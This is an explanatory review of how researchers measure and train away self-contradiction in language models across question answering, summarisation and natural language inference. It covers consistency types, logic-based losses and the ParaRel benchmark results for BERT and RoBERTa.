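# Testing Whether Language Models Contradict Themselves in Question Answering, Dialogue, Summarisation and Natural Language Inference

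## What counts as a contradiction

A language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, contradicts itself when two of its outputs cannot both be true. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. If a model gives both 1912 and 1915 as the year a ship sank, at least one of the years is wrong. Researchers call a model's outputs on related inputs consistent when they do not contradict each other. Consistent outputs may still be false.

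Suppose a tester puts five questions about birds to two models.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do birds have feet? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a sparrow a bird? (fact) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do sparrows belong to the birds? (paraphrase) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it false that a sparrow is a bird? (negation) | No | No | Yes |
| Does a sparrow have feet? (consequence) | Yes | No | No |

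Model A gets four answers out of five right and contradicts itself. Model B gets one right, and its answers fit together perfectly.

Both patterns occur in practice. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, report that the question-answering model Macaw made exactly Model A's mistake about the sparrow. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, report a case of Model B's pattern. They gave BERT-large, a Google model, three differently worded sentences with a gap where the maker of Yahoo! Messenger belonged, and it filled the gap with "Microsoft" all three times.

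True answers cannot contradict one another, so at least one answer in any contradiction is wrong. Accuracy scores can still miss the contradiction, because the wrong answer may be to a question nobody scores, or the average may hide it. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) illustrates this with ten sentence pairs, tested in their original order and again with the sentences swapped. A model that errs on the last two pairs in the original order and the first two in the swapped order scores 80% both times, yet its two sets of answers conflict on four of the ten pairs.

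Researchers test models at different stages of training. A pretrained model, like BERT-large above, has only learned to predict words in a large body of text, so testers usually give it a sentence to complete. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on labelled examples of a particular task. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on many kinds of request paired with suitable responses, so testers can ask it a question as a user would.

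### Other outputs, a document, the world

An output can conflict with the model's other outputs, with a supplied document, or with the facts. If a news report mistakenly places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, a summary that repeats the error agrees with its source but is false, while a summary that says Paris is true but unsupported by the source. If the model writes "Lyon" in the summary but answers "Paris" when a user asks where the tower is, its two outputs conflict, although each may be the proper response to its own task.

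For summaries, researchers use "factual consistency" to mean that the source document supports what the summary asserts. This is stricter than requiring that the summary not contradict the document. For example, a summary that adds a visitor count the document never mentions fails, even though it contradicts nothing in the document. The word "factual" can mislead, because the summary is checked only against the document, which may be wrong.

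The four tasks usually differ in what a model's output is compared with. Question answering tests mostly compare a model's answers to related questions with each other, while ordinary accuracy scores measure whether the answers match the world. Dialogue tests compare a statement with what the same speaker said earlier in the conversation, and summarisation tests compare a summary with its source. Natural language inference, explained below, is a task of judging sentence pairs, and its consistency tests compare a model's judgements on related pairs.

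Published definitions often blur these distinctions. Jang and colleagues define factual consistency as producing outputs "not contradictory to the common facts and given context". Neither summary of the mistaken news report can meet that definition, because "Lyon" conflicts with the facts and "Paris" with the context. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is narrower, covering agreement among a model's own expressions but not conflicts with what the user supplies.

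In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no single agreed definition of consistency. Some authors devise one to suit their experiment, others use a very broad one, and some give none. The choice of definition can change whether a model's answers count as consistent. Jang and colleagues list one definition that requires the same decision in contexts that mean the same, which BERT's three "Microsoft" answers satisfy, and another that requires logically or factually accurate statements, which they do not. "Self-consistency" is also the name of a technique for improving answers, in which a model produces several and the final answer is chosen by majority vote.

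### Natural language inference and its three labels

A model can learn to decide whether two texts contradict each other. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and chooses a label. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either.

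The best-known collection of such pairs is SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one new caption for each label. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

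The last example is not a contradiction in strict logic, where two sentences contradict each other only if no possible situation makes both true. There could be two dogs in the field and other pets on the couch. NLI uses a looser standard, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together, assuming both describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues show that the label can depend on this assumption. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if there was only one sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. But if annotators always assumed a single event, a sentence saying that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court would contradict one saying that someone had a sandwich for lunch. SNLI removes most of the ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photograph. The ambiguity remains in free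 text, where a model that mentions a sinking in each ocean may have described two boats.

People do not always agree on the labels either. About 57,000 SNLI pairs have five judgements each. All five matched on 58% of these pairs, and at least three matched on 98%. Agreement was highest for contradiction and lowest for neutral. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a harder case, in which the premise is about technological advances coming in waves and the hypothesis is about advances in electronics. Of 100 annotators, 82 chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Added information can also change a label. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), models must write context that makes a contradictory pair compatible. For the field and the couch, that context could be that the dogs came indoors an hour later.

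These uncertainties matter beyond NLI because many tests use an NLI model to decide whether two outputs conflict. Mitchell and colleagues first turn each question and answer into a statement, so that "Is a sparrow a bird?" with the answer "Yes" becomes "A sparrow is a bird." An NLI model then labels pairs of statements. Other researchers had already used NLI models to detect contradictions in dialogue and summaries. With this method, researchers don't have to write out every logical rule by hand, but the NLI model's errors carry over into the tested model's score.

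### Four types of consistency

The most useful classification comes from BECEL, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that covers several tasks. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned fourteen models on each task and compared each model's predictions on original and altered inputs. In the formulas below, M(x) is the model's output for input x.

Semantic consistency is giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same:

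M(x) = M(y) whenever x and y have the same meaning.

BERT-large broke this rule on the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, it gave "Amsterdam" after "was born in", "Madagascar" after "is native to" and "Luxembourg" after a third wording. Only Amsterdam is right. The formula is slightly stricter than the idea behind it, because different answers need not conflict. A city and its country can both be correct birthplaces, and Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on relations that allow one answer per subject.

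Negation consistency links a statement p to its denial:

p is true if and only if not-p is false.

One BECEL premise describes a man in a blue shirt relaxing on some rocks. A model contradicts itself if it labels both "A man is wearing a blue shirt" and "A man is not wearing a blue shirt" as entailment. When deciding whether two sentences were equivalent, the fourteen models failed to change their answer after a negation in 25% to 91% of cases. On SNLI they failed in only 5% to 30%, but Jang and colleagues distrust this better result because almost 68% of SNLI's training pairs with a negated hypothesis are labelled contradiction, so a model can pass by reacting to the word "not". Their score is also lenient, since any change of label counts as a pass, even from entailment to neutral.

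Symmetric consistency concerns inputs made of two texts:

M(x, y) = M(y, x).

A model asked whether two sentences mean the same thing should give the same answer whichever sentence it reads first. Five people who answered 30 such questions each were inconsistent on 0.7% of them, compared with 3.7% to 14.5% for the models. In NLI, the order is irrelevant only for some labels. "Two dogs are running outdoors" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse is not true. If one sentence contradicts another, however, the second also contradicts the first. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, found that when BERT labelled a pair as a contradiction, it had about a 60% chance of giving the swapped pair a different label.

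Transitive consistency requires a model to accept what follows from a chain of its own answers:

if X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z.

Macaw's answers about the sparrow break such a chain. BECEL has a subtler case with the word "back". A model decides that the word has the same sense in "The horse refuses to back" and "The wind backed", and again in "The wind backed" and "The train backed into the station", but then finds different senses for the horse and the train. Even when the models had judged both earlier pairs correctly, they broke the rule in 45% to 53% of these word-sense cases, about what random guessing would give. On SNLI the figure was 2.5% to 10.4%, so a model's consistency on one task is evidently a poor guide to its consistency on another.

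*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) reuses the semantic, negation and symmetric cases from these tests to study instruction-tuned models, which are newer than the models the tests were built for.

### Changing the input or repeating it

A tester needs at least two outputs to compare, and Novikova and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting them. In input-based sampling, the tester changes the question, for instance by paraphrasing it. In output-based sampling, the tester asks the same question several times, relying on randomness in the model's sampling to vary the answer.

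Tests that alter a model's input depend on the quality of the alterations. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, for example, a different answer is not a fault. For BECEL, three annotators rated how close each paraphrase was to the original from 1 to 5, and Jang and colleagues kept those that averaged at least 4.

Repeated sampling has a different weakness, because the inconsistency it measures depends on a setting called temperature. A model assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. Temperature T makes each token's chance of being drawn proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. At T = 1, two independent draws disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the draws disagree 37.5% of the time, although the model is unchanged.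 Novikova and colleagues warn that high temperature may inflate inconsistency by making the software pick tokens that the model would normally avoid.

The usual remedy is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) used it when giving models each multiple-choice question with its options in ten different orders, so that any disagreement would come from the reordering. But greedy decoding hides how strongly a model favours an answer, because it outputs "yes" whether the model prefers it by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

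### Why consistency alone proves little

Giving the same answer every time is the easiest way to avoid contradicting oneself over a paraphrase. For comparison, Elazar and colleagues included a program that ignored the subject of the question and always named the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Training can make a real model more consistent but less accurate. In one experiment, BERT-base was trained to make its predictions for paraphrases match, without the word-prediction training that normally ran alongside. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, and accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared ten recent models and found that those that agreed more with their own earlier outputs also reproduced more physician-confirmed medical errors.

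Asking about both p and not-p exposes a program that always answers "yes", because it contradicts itself by affirming both. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything still passes this test, since it has asserted nothing about the subject that it could contradict.

Some rules are also easy to satisfy by luck. If two statements each come out true or false on a coin flip, the rule "both or neither" holds half the time, and the rule "if p, then q" holds three times out of four, because only a true p with a false q breaks it. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, therefore subtract the chance level:

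adjusted score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A model that satisfies an "if p, then q" rule with probability 0.80 seems to do well, but the adjustment lowers that figure to 0.20. Current pretrained models did poorly on the tests of negation, mutually exclusive statements and consistency, and larger models satisfied certain rules less often than smaller ones.

Another safeguard is to require answers to be both correct and consistent. Elazar and colleagues credit a model with a fact only if it answers correctly under every wording. Cavalin and colleagues let the tester choose the threshold, so a question that a model answers correctly in seven of ten orderings counts at 0.7 but not at 1.0. Under either method, a model gets no credit for repeating the same wrong answer. But both methods require an answer key, and much of the appeal of looking for contradictions is that it works without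 one.

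## Logical rules for natural language inference

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li and colleagues wrote logical rules for how NLI labels should fit together, counted how often models broke them, and then trained a model to break them less often. One such rule is that if P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. In the paper's opening example, P is "John is on a train to Berlin", H is "John is traveling to Berlin", and Z is "John is having lunch in Berlin". An NLI model available as an online demo in 2019 predicted the first two relations but not the third.

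### Symmetry and transitivity

In the formulas below, E(P,H) means that the model labels premise P and hypothesis H as entailment. C and N stand for contradiction and neutral in the same way. The symmetry rule is that P contradicts H if and only if H contradicts P:

C(P,H) ↔ C(H,P)

Four more rules link the labels of three sentences (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

- E(P,H) ∧ E(H,Z) → E(P,Z)
- E(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → C(P,Z)
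- N(P,H) ∧ E(H,Z) → ¬C(P,Z)
- N(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → ¬E(P,Z)

John's journey to Berlin falls under the second. The two rules that begin with a neutral pair are less obvious. Suppose H entails Z and P contradicts Z. If H is true, then Z is true, so P must be false. P therefore contradicts H and cannot be neutral towards it. The same reasoning works if H contradicts Z and P entails Z.

Three pairs with three possible labels each give 27 combinations. The four rules forbid only six of these, so random labelling would satisfy all four rules 78% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* rates how strict each rule is. For statements that are either true or false, transitivity has a rating of 0.193 and negation has a rating of 1.0. These ratings match the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of random answers that satisfy the rule, which is seven in eight for transitivity and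 one in two for negation.

### Two ways to count violations

Li and colleagues used two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all cases in which the model breaks a rule:

global rate = cases with a violation / all cases

The conditional violation rate leaves out the cases where no rule applies:

conditional rate = cases with a violation / cases where some rule's "if" part holds

The symmetry rule consists of two "if" rules, one for each direction, so it applies whenever the model labels a pair a contradiction in at least one order. Here are invented results for two models that each labelled ten pairs in both orders.

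| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in both orders | 2 | 0 |
| Contradiction in one order only | 4 | 1 |
| Contradiction in neither order | 4 | 9 |
| Global rate | 4/10 = 40% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Conditional rate | 4/6 = 67% | 1/1 = 100% |

Model 2 has the better global rate only because it predicts contradiction just once. That prediction breaks the rule, which makes its conditional rate 100%. A program that answered "neutral" to everything would score a perfect 0% globally and have no conditional rate. The conditional rate can also mislead, since Model 2's is based on a single pair, so a model should do well on both.

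An ordinary labelled example is also a rule of this kind. Its "if" part is always true, and its "then" part requires the model to choose the annotator's label. Both violation rates then equal the model's error rate, so ordinary error is a special case of inconsistency in this sense.

### From a rule to a training loss

Training changes a model in small steps, each meant to lower a number called the loss. A count of violations makes a poor loss because it changes only when a label changes. Li and colleagues therefore replaced each label with the probability the model gives it, written in lower case, so c(P,H) is the probability of contradiction.

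The next step is to do logic with probabilities. A t-norm is a function that extends "and" from true and false to all the numbers between 0 and 1. The product t-norm simply multiplies, so "A and B" becomes a × b. The matching version of "if A then B" is

min(1, b/a).

This equals 1, full satisfaction, when B is at least as probable as A. Otherwise it is the ratio of the two.

For a labelled example, the "if" part has probability 1, so the rule's value is just y, the probability that the model gives the annotator's label. A whole dataset is a long "and" of such rules, and its value is the product of all the y's. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and turns maximising into minimising:

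loss = sum of −log y

This is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers on labelled data. The same method therefore produces both this loss and the new ones.

For symmetry, the two "if" rules give

min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P)).

One factor is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. Its negative logarithm is

|log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|.

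Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 with the sentences in one order and 0.3 in the other. The factors are 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and 1, so the loss is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. Training can reduce the loss by raising the 0.3 or lowering the 0.9, and the formula does not favour the correct change.

The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same loss of 1.10, although the model would not predict contradiction in either order and so breaks no rule. Almost any pair of sentences therefore affects training. In the first pass through the data, the symmetry loss was above zero for more than 97% of the unlabelled pairs.

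Transitivity works the same way. If the model gives e(P,H) = 0.9 and c(H,Z) = 0.8 for the sentences about John, the "if" part has the value 0.72. With c(P,Z) = 0.2, the loss is log(0.72/0.2), about 1.28, and it disappears once c(P,Z) reaches 0.72. The full training loss adds the three parts, with weights λ that set how much each kind of consistency counts:

L = L(labels) + λ₁ L(symmetry) + λ₂ L(transitivity)

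### What the extra training changed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar collection that covers more kinds of text. They then fine-tuned it again with the consistency losses, using three unlabelled datasets. The first was the labelled pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped. The second was 100,000 triples of captions on the same topic from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The third was one pair from each triple, used in both orders. They tested the models on another 100,000 triples. Because a second round of training might help by itself, they also fine-tuned a model twice without the consistency losses.

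The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above it.

| Training | Symmetry violations, global | Symmetry violations, conditional | Transitivity violations, global | Transitivity violations, conditional | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 18.1 | 59.6 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| Labels only, twice | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 84.0 |
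| With swapped labelled pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| And unlabelled pairs | 1.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| And unlabelled triples | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 90.2 | 84.2 |

BERT was no more consistent than an LSTM, an older and less accurate type of network, which had conditional rates of 53.6% for symmetry and 16.0% for transitivity. Training on labels alone did not make BERT very consistent either. With the new losses and only 1% of the labels, its conditional symmetry rate was 34.0%, far better than the 59.6% it reached with all the labels and no consistency training.

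Li and colleagues describe the 60% figure as the chance that BERT, having labelled a pair as a contradiction, gives the swapped pair a different label, but their counts from one run put that chance at 43%. In that run, BERT labelled 18,679 pairs as contradictions in the original order, and 7,967 of them received a different label when swapped. The 60% comes from a different calculation: BERT chose contradiction in at least one order for 26,803 pairs, and in only one order for 16,091 of them. The other studies of symmetry described below count in one direction, so 43% is the number to compare with theirs.

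Accuracy hardly changed as consistency improved, partly because Li and colleagues chose the weights by accuracy on held-out labelled data. They report that larger weights made accuracy significantly worse.

Violations also fell in large part because the model chose "neutral" more often. In the run with detailed counts, the number of pairs labelled neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425, while the number with a contradiction in either order fell from 26,803 to 5,327. If 60% of those remaining contradictions had still been one-sided, the global rate would have dropped from 16.1% to 3.2%. It actually dropped to 1.3%, so agreement did improve, but most of the fall came from the rule's "if" part being met less often. This accounts for nearly all of the fall for the rule in the Berlin example, whose global rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% while its conditional rate only went from 49.6% to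 46.5%.

Neutral may well be the right label for two captions of different photographs, but nobody labelled these pairs, so we can't tell from the scores whether the new answers were better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with no labelled data, the consistency losses can make the model predict neutral for every pair. They also doubt that the standard test sets would reveal this problem, because those sets contain equal shares of the three labels, whereas most pairs of sentences are unrelated.

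### Searching for violations

A year earlier, Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, trained NLI models on logical rules. They searched for sentences that made a model contradict itself, rather than sampling sentences at random. They used the symmetry of contradiction, the transitivity of entailment, and the rule that every sentence entails itself. They also used two rules under which H does not contradict P if P entails H or is neutral towards it. These two rules follow from the symmetry of contradiction, but checking them separately shows whether the model labelled the reverse pair as entailment or neutral.

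Their loss is a difference where the later method uses a ratio:

max(0, probability of the "if" part − probability of the "then" part)

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.6, but 0.03 and 0.01 give only 0.02, so this version gives more weight to cases where the model is confident. When the "if" part has two conditions, its probability is the smaller of their two probabilities, a choice known as the Gödel t-norm.

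The search started from sentences in the training data or from a language model. It changed a word, deleted a phrase or inserted one from another sentence, looking for changes that raised the loss. A language model screened out implausible sentences. In one example, the first sentence described a boy drinking from a water fountain, and the second was "A male is getting a drink of water". The third began as a copy of the second, and replacing "male" with "man" in it raised the loss from 0.00 to 0.94. The tested model predicted that the first sentence entailed the second and that the second entailed the third, but not that the first entailed the third. Its prediction that the second entailed the third was wrong, because a male can be a boy.

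Before any extra training, Minervini and Riedel tested three pre-BERT networks on SNLI's training pairs. When the two sentences in each pair were swapped, the networks changed their labels for 9.8%, 16.7% and 46.2% of the pairs they had labelled as contradictions. The weakest network also did not label a sentence as entailing itself in 23.8% of cases.

They then alternated between finding violations and training the networks to avoid them. For testing, they took the 100 SNLI test pairs on which a network called DAM was most inconsistent, added the swapped version of each, and labelled the swapped pairs by hand. DAM's accuracy on this set rose from 47.4% to 83.3%, while its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test barely changed, from 86.3% to 86.4%. This is stronger evidence than a fall in violations alone, because the hand labels show that DAM gave more correct answers. However, the set was built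 from DAM's worst failures, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect on typical sentences.

### Are the rules right?

Human annotators sometimes break the symmetry rule, even though it seems indisputable. *Correcting Contradictions* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) examined SICK, a set of 9,840 sentence pairs derived from picture captions. Annotators had labelled the pairs in both orders, but no annotator saw the same pair in both. In 611 pairs, the label was contradiction in one order but not in the other. The other label was neutral in nearly all of these pairs and entailment in eight.

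Some of the 611 pairs were ungrammatical or nonsensical, and some labels were wrong. The most common problem was uncertainty about who or what the sentences described. In one pair, "A fearful little boy" is on a climbing wall in the first sentence and on the ground in the second. As with the two sinking boats, the sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same boy. Symmetry holds under either assumption, as long as the reader makes the same one in both orders. An apparent inconsistency can therefore come from a change in what the reader takes the sentences to be about.

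Bowman and colleagues reduced this uncertainty in SNLI by tying both sentences to one photograph, but the random captions in Li and colleagues' test may come from different photographs. A model given two captions about dogs has to guess whether to treat them as one scene. Some of the 43% may come from that guess.

Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found in *Reverse-engineering NLI* that tying the sentences to a photograph does not remove the problem either. They took 3,023 SNLI contradictions that a RoBERTa-based model had labelled correctly and swapped the two sentences in each. The model still labelled 79.5% as contradictions, but changed its label to neutral for 20.1%. They read 50 of the pairs whose label changed, and 25 had "The man" or something similar in the new premise and "A man" in the new hypothesis, compared with only eight of 50 pairs that kept their label. Crowdworkers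 naturally write "the man" for someone the caption has already introduced, so when the order is reversed, "a man" seems to refer to someone else.

Blanck and colleagues also asked which definition of the labels would make the rules valid. The ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic fails because "if P then H" is true whenever P is false or H is true, so every pair is an entailment or a contradiction and none is neutral. Under a better definition, P contradicts H if H is false in every possible situation where P is true. Contradiction is then symmetric, meaning that if P contradicts H, H also contradicts P. But because SNLI's premises describe real photographs, one can also require that the premise be possible, which creates an exception to symmetry. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is asleep and wide awake", but the reverse pair counts as neutral because its premise could never be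 true.

Blanck and colleagues think this last definition fits their model's behaviour better. However, the comparison is uneven for swapped contradictions, because the definition with the exception only rules out entailment, which the model avoided 99.6% of the time, while the other requires contradiction. Changes of reference, such as "a man" for "the man", also explain many of the switched pairs without requiring any sentence to be impossible.

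The transitivity rules are less reliable because they assume that entailment is strict. Kalouli and colleagues quote an earlier definition under which a hypothesis need only be "most likely true" to someone who has read the premise. By that standard, "There is a penguin on the beach" entails "There is a bird on the beach", which entails that there is an animal on the beach that can fly, but the first sentence does not entail this last claim.

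Researchers can also state a rule wrongly. Jang and colleagues derived a rule for BECEL from those of Li and colleagues: if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z. Blanck and colleagues show that this rule does not always hold. "A brown dog is running" entails "A dog is running" and contradicts "The dog that is running is white", but the last two sentences can both be true. A model that labels all three pairs correctly would therefore fail the test.

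### Other sentences and larger models

Models break the transitivity rules much more often on some sentences than on others. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, replaced one word of a hypothesis with its antonym, such as "safe" with "dangerous". The tested model first labelled the original and altered hypotheses as a pair, in both orders. Wu and Last kept a case only if both labels were entailment or both were contradiction, and then checked whether the model's label for the premise and the altered hypothesis obeyed the rules. The altered hypothesis did not have to be a true opposite of the original, because they tested the model only against its own labels.

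Blanck and colleagues extended SNLI pairs with a third sentence that a large language model had written to follow from the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. The table shows their results alongside the others. Each figure is the percentage of cases where the rule applied and the model broke it.

| Rule | Li and colleagues: BERT, before and after consistency training | Wu and Last: four models, SNLI sentences | Blanck and colleagues: RoBERTa-based model |
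|---|---|---|---|
| E ∧ E → E | 16.0, then 15.1 | 5.0 to 19.4 | 3.2 |
| E ∧ C → C | 49.6, then 46.5 | 14.7 to 28.6 | 1.7 |
| N ∧ E → ¬C | 9.0, then 1.8 | 1.1 to 5.7 | 3.0 |
| N ∧ C → ¬E | 9.3, then 4.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.3 |

Across the table, models follow the Berlin rule (E ∧ C → C) anywhere from about half the time to almost always. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Blanck and colleagues counted only cases where the model had labelled the first two pairs correctly. They also noticed that the model tended to give a repeated hypothesis the same label as before, even with a different premise. After a neutral pair and a contradiction, for example, it chose contradiction 87% of the time, although the rule also allows neutral. The same tendency would produce the right answer to the Berlin rule without any reasoning from the first sentence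 to the third.

Mathematics should be a cleaner test of symmetry, since its statements do not describe scenes or events. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to label sentences from category theory abstracts. About one in ten of the contradiction judgements (49 of 495) were not symmetric. (The paper also gives the total as five times 93, which is 465, but the rate is about the same.) In 3 of 2,312 cases, a model failed an even simpler test by not labelling a sentence as entailing itself. One of these outputs gave the label neutral, with the explanation that the two statements were identical and so there was no inference to make.

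de Paiva and colleagues remark that the models did better on symmetry than the human annotators of SICK. The numbers do not support that comparison. The 611 asymmetric pairs in SICK are 6% of all its pairs, a global rate, whereas one in ten is a share of contradictions only. Mathematical language was not free of ambiguity either. If one sentence mentions "group B" and another "group C", the letters may name two different groups or just be placeholders for any group.

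Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested consistency within a single hypothesis. They used a language model to split each hypothesis into small claims. In one example, the premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". Its claims include that there are two people, that they are men, and that the cutting is by hand. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every claim. If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one claim must be neutral and none may contradict the premise. If the hypothesis contradicts the premise, at least one claim must also contradict it. The test counted only claims that the tested model had first labelled as following from the hypothesis.

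On 1,000 SNLI examples, six large language models followed these rules in 74.4% to 87.9% of cases. GPT-4o was the most consistent, but GPT-4o mini was slightly more accurate, at 89.8% against 88.5%. All six were less consistent when their label for the whole hypothesis was wrong. For Llama 3 8B, consistency dropped from 88.2% on correctly labelled examples to 41.2% on the others. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are not a guide to current models.

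One of the rules is also too strict. Suppose the premise is that exactly one of two people has an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that both do. Neither "the man has an umbrella" nor "the woman has an umbrella" contradicts the premise, but together they do. A model that labelled all three statements correctly would be marked inconsistent. GPT-4o was consistent 79.2% of the time when it chose contradiction and 92.7% when it chose neutral, and such cases may account for some of the difference.

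## Asking a pretrained model for the same fact in different words

The sentences about Yahoo! Messenger and Adriaan Pauw that BERT-large completed come from ParaRel, a collection of reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences. Elazar and colleagues built it to measure how often pretrained models contradict themselves about facts. Two of its sentences are "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". A model that answers NBC to one and ABC to the other contradicts itself, because a show has only one original network.

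### How ParaRel works

Each fact in ParaRel links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the relation "originally aired on" links the series *Homeland* to the network Showtime. Each relation has between two and twenty patterns, which are sentences with slots for the subject and the object. ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations.

Elazar and colleagues began with one pattern per relation from LAMA, an earlier test of factual knowledge. They added the correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection, then patterns from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and some wordings of their own. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any pattern they could not agree on. Graduate students then judged 156 pairs of paraphrases and 61 control pairs that expressed different relations. The students agreed with the intended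 answer for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls.

The consistency score uses only the 31 relations that allow one object per subject, and the blank stands for the object. If the blank stood for the subject, a prompt could have many right answers, as "___ was born in Amsterdam" does.

A model that can choose any word may complete "originally aired on" with "TV", which is sensible English but doesn't name a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore restricted the models to the objects listed for each relation. This makes the test easier, so low scores are stronger evidence of inconsistency. But it also forces a model to answer when it hasn't learned the fact, so some contradictions will be between guesses.

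### Scoring the answers

A set of n patterns gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers to compare. Suppose a model answers four patterns about *Seinfeld* with NBC, NBC, NBC and ABC. Only the three NBC–NBC pairs agree, out of six, so the score is 50%.

A single answer that differs from the rest lowers a relation's score more when the relation has fewer patterns. With n patterns, that answer disagrees with the other n − 1, so 2/n of all pairs are inconsistent, which is half with four patterns and a tenth with twenty. This makes scores hard to compare between relations with different numbers of patterns.

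The stricter measure counts a fact only if the model gives the right object for every pattern, so the four answers about *Seinfeld* fail. Ordinary accuracy uses only LAMA's original pattern.

The table gives percentages, averaged over relations. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the model gave the right object for at least one pattern.

| Model | Right on original pattern | Pairs that agree | Right on every pattern | Pairs that agree, "known" facts | Pairs that agree, "unknown" facts |
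|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | 23.1 | 100 | 23.1 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.2 | 48.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.5 | 46.8 |

BERT-large gave different answers to almost four in ten pairs of paraphrases. It answered correctly with at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but with every wording for only 29.5%. Estimates of how much it knows therefore depend heavily on how many wordings it has to get right.

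Both models were more consistent on known facts. If anything, the way the facts were split works against this result, since a model that gives many different answers has more chances to give the right one. But "known" is a generous label, because the program that always names the most common object would count as knowing 23% of the facts.

Consistency also varied a great deal by relation. BERT-large was 92% consistent for capitals but 44% for owners. Its answers agreed just 78.7% of the time even when two patterns used the same vocabulary and the same grammatical link between subject and object, and differed only in things like tense or word order.

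RoBERTa's lower scores were surprising because it was newer than BERT and better at many other tasks. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT benefited from training mainly on Wikipedia, while RoBERTa's larger and more varied training text may have contained conflicting claims. When they tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, accuracy rose steadily from 11.2% with a million tokens to 38.0% with a billion. But the million-token model was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on ten million (29.8%) or a hundred million (31.5%).

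### Representations and a consistency loss

BERT converts the blank into a list of numbers called a representation and predicts the missing word from it. If BERT stored facts independently of wording, its representations for the capital of France should be close together whatever the pattern. Elazar and colleagues sorted the representations into clusters and found that these mostly grouped them by pattern rather than by subject, even for capitals, where BERT-large's answers usually agreed. For nearly all the models, the clustering had almost no correlation with consistency, so similar representations do not reliably indicate that the answers will match.

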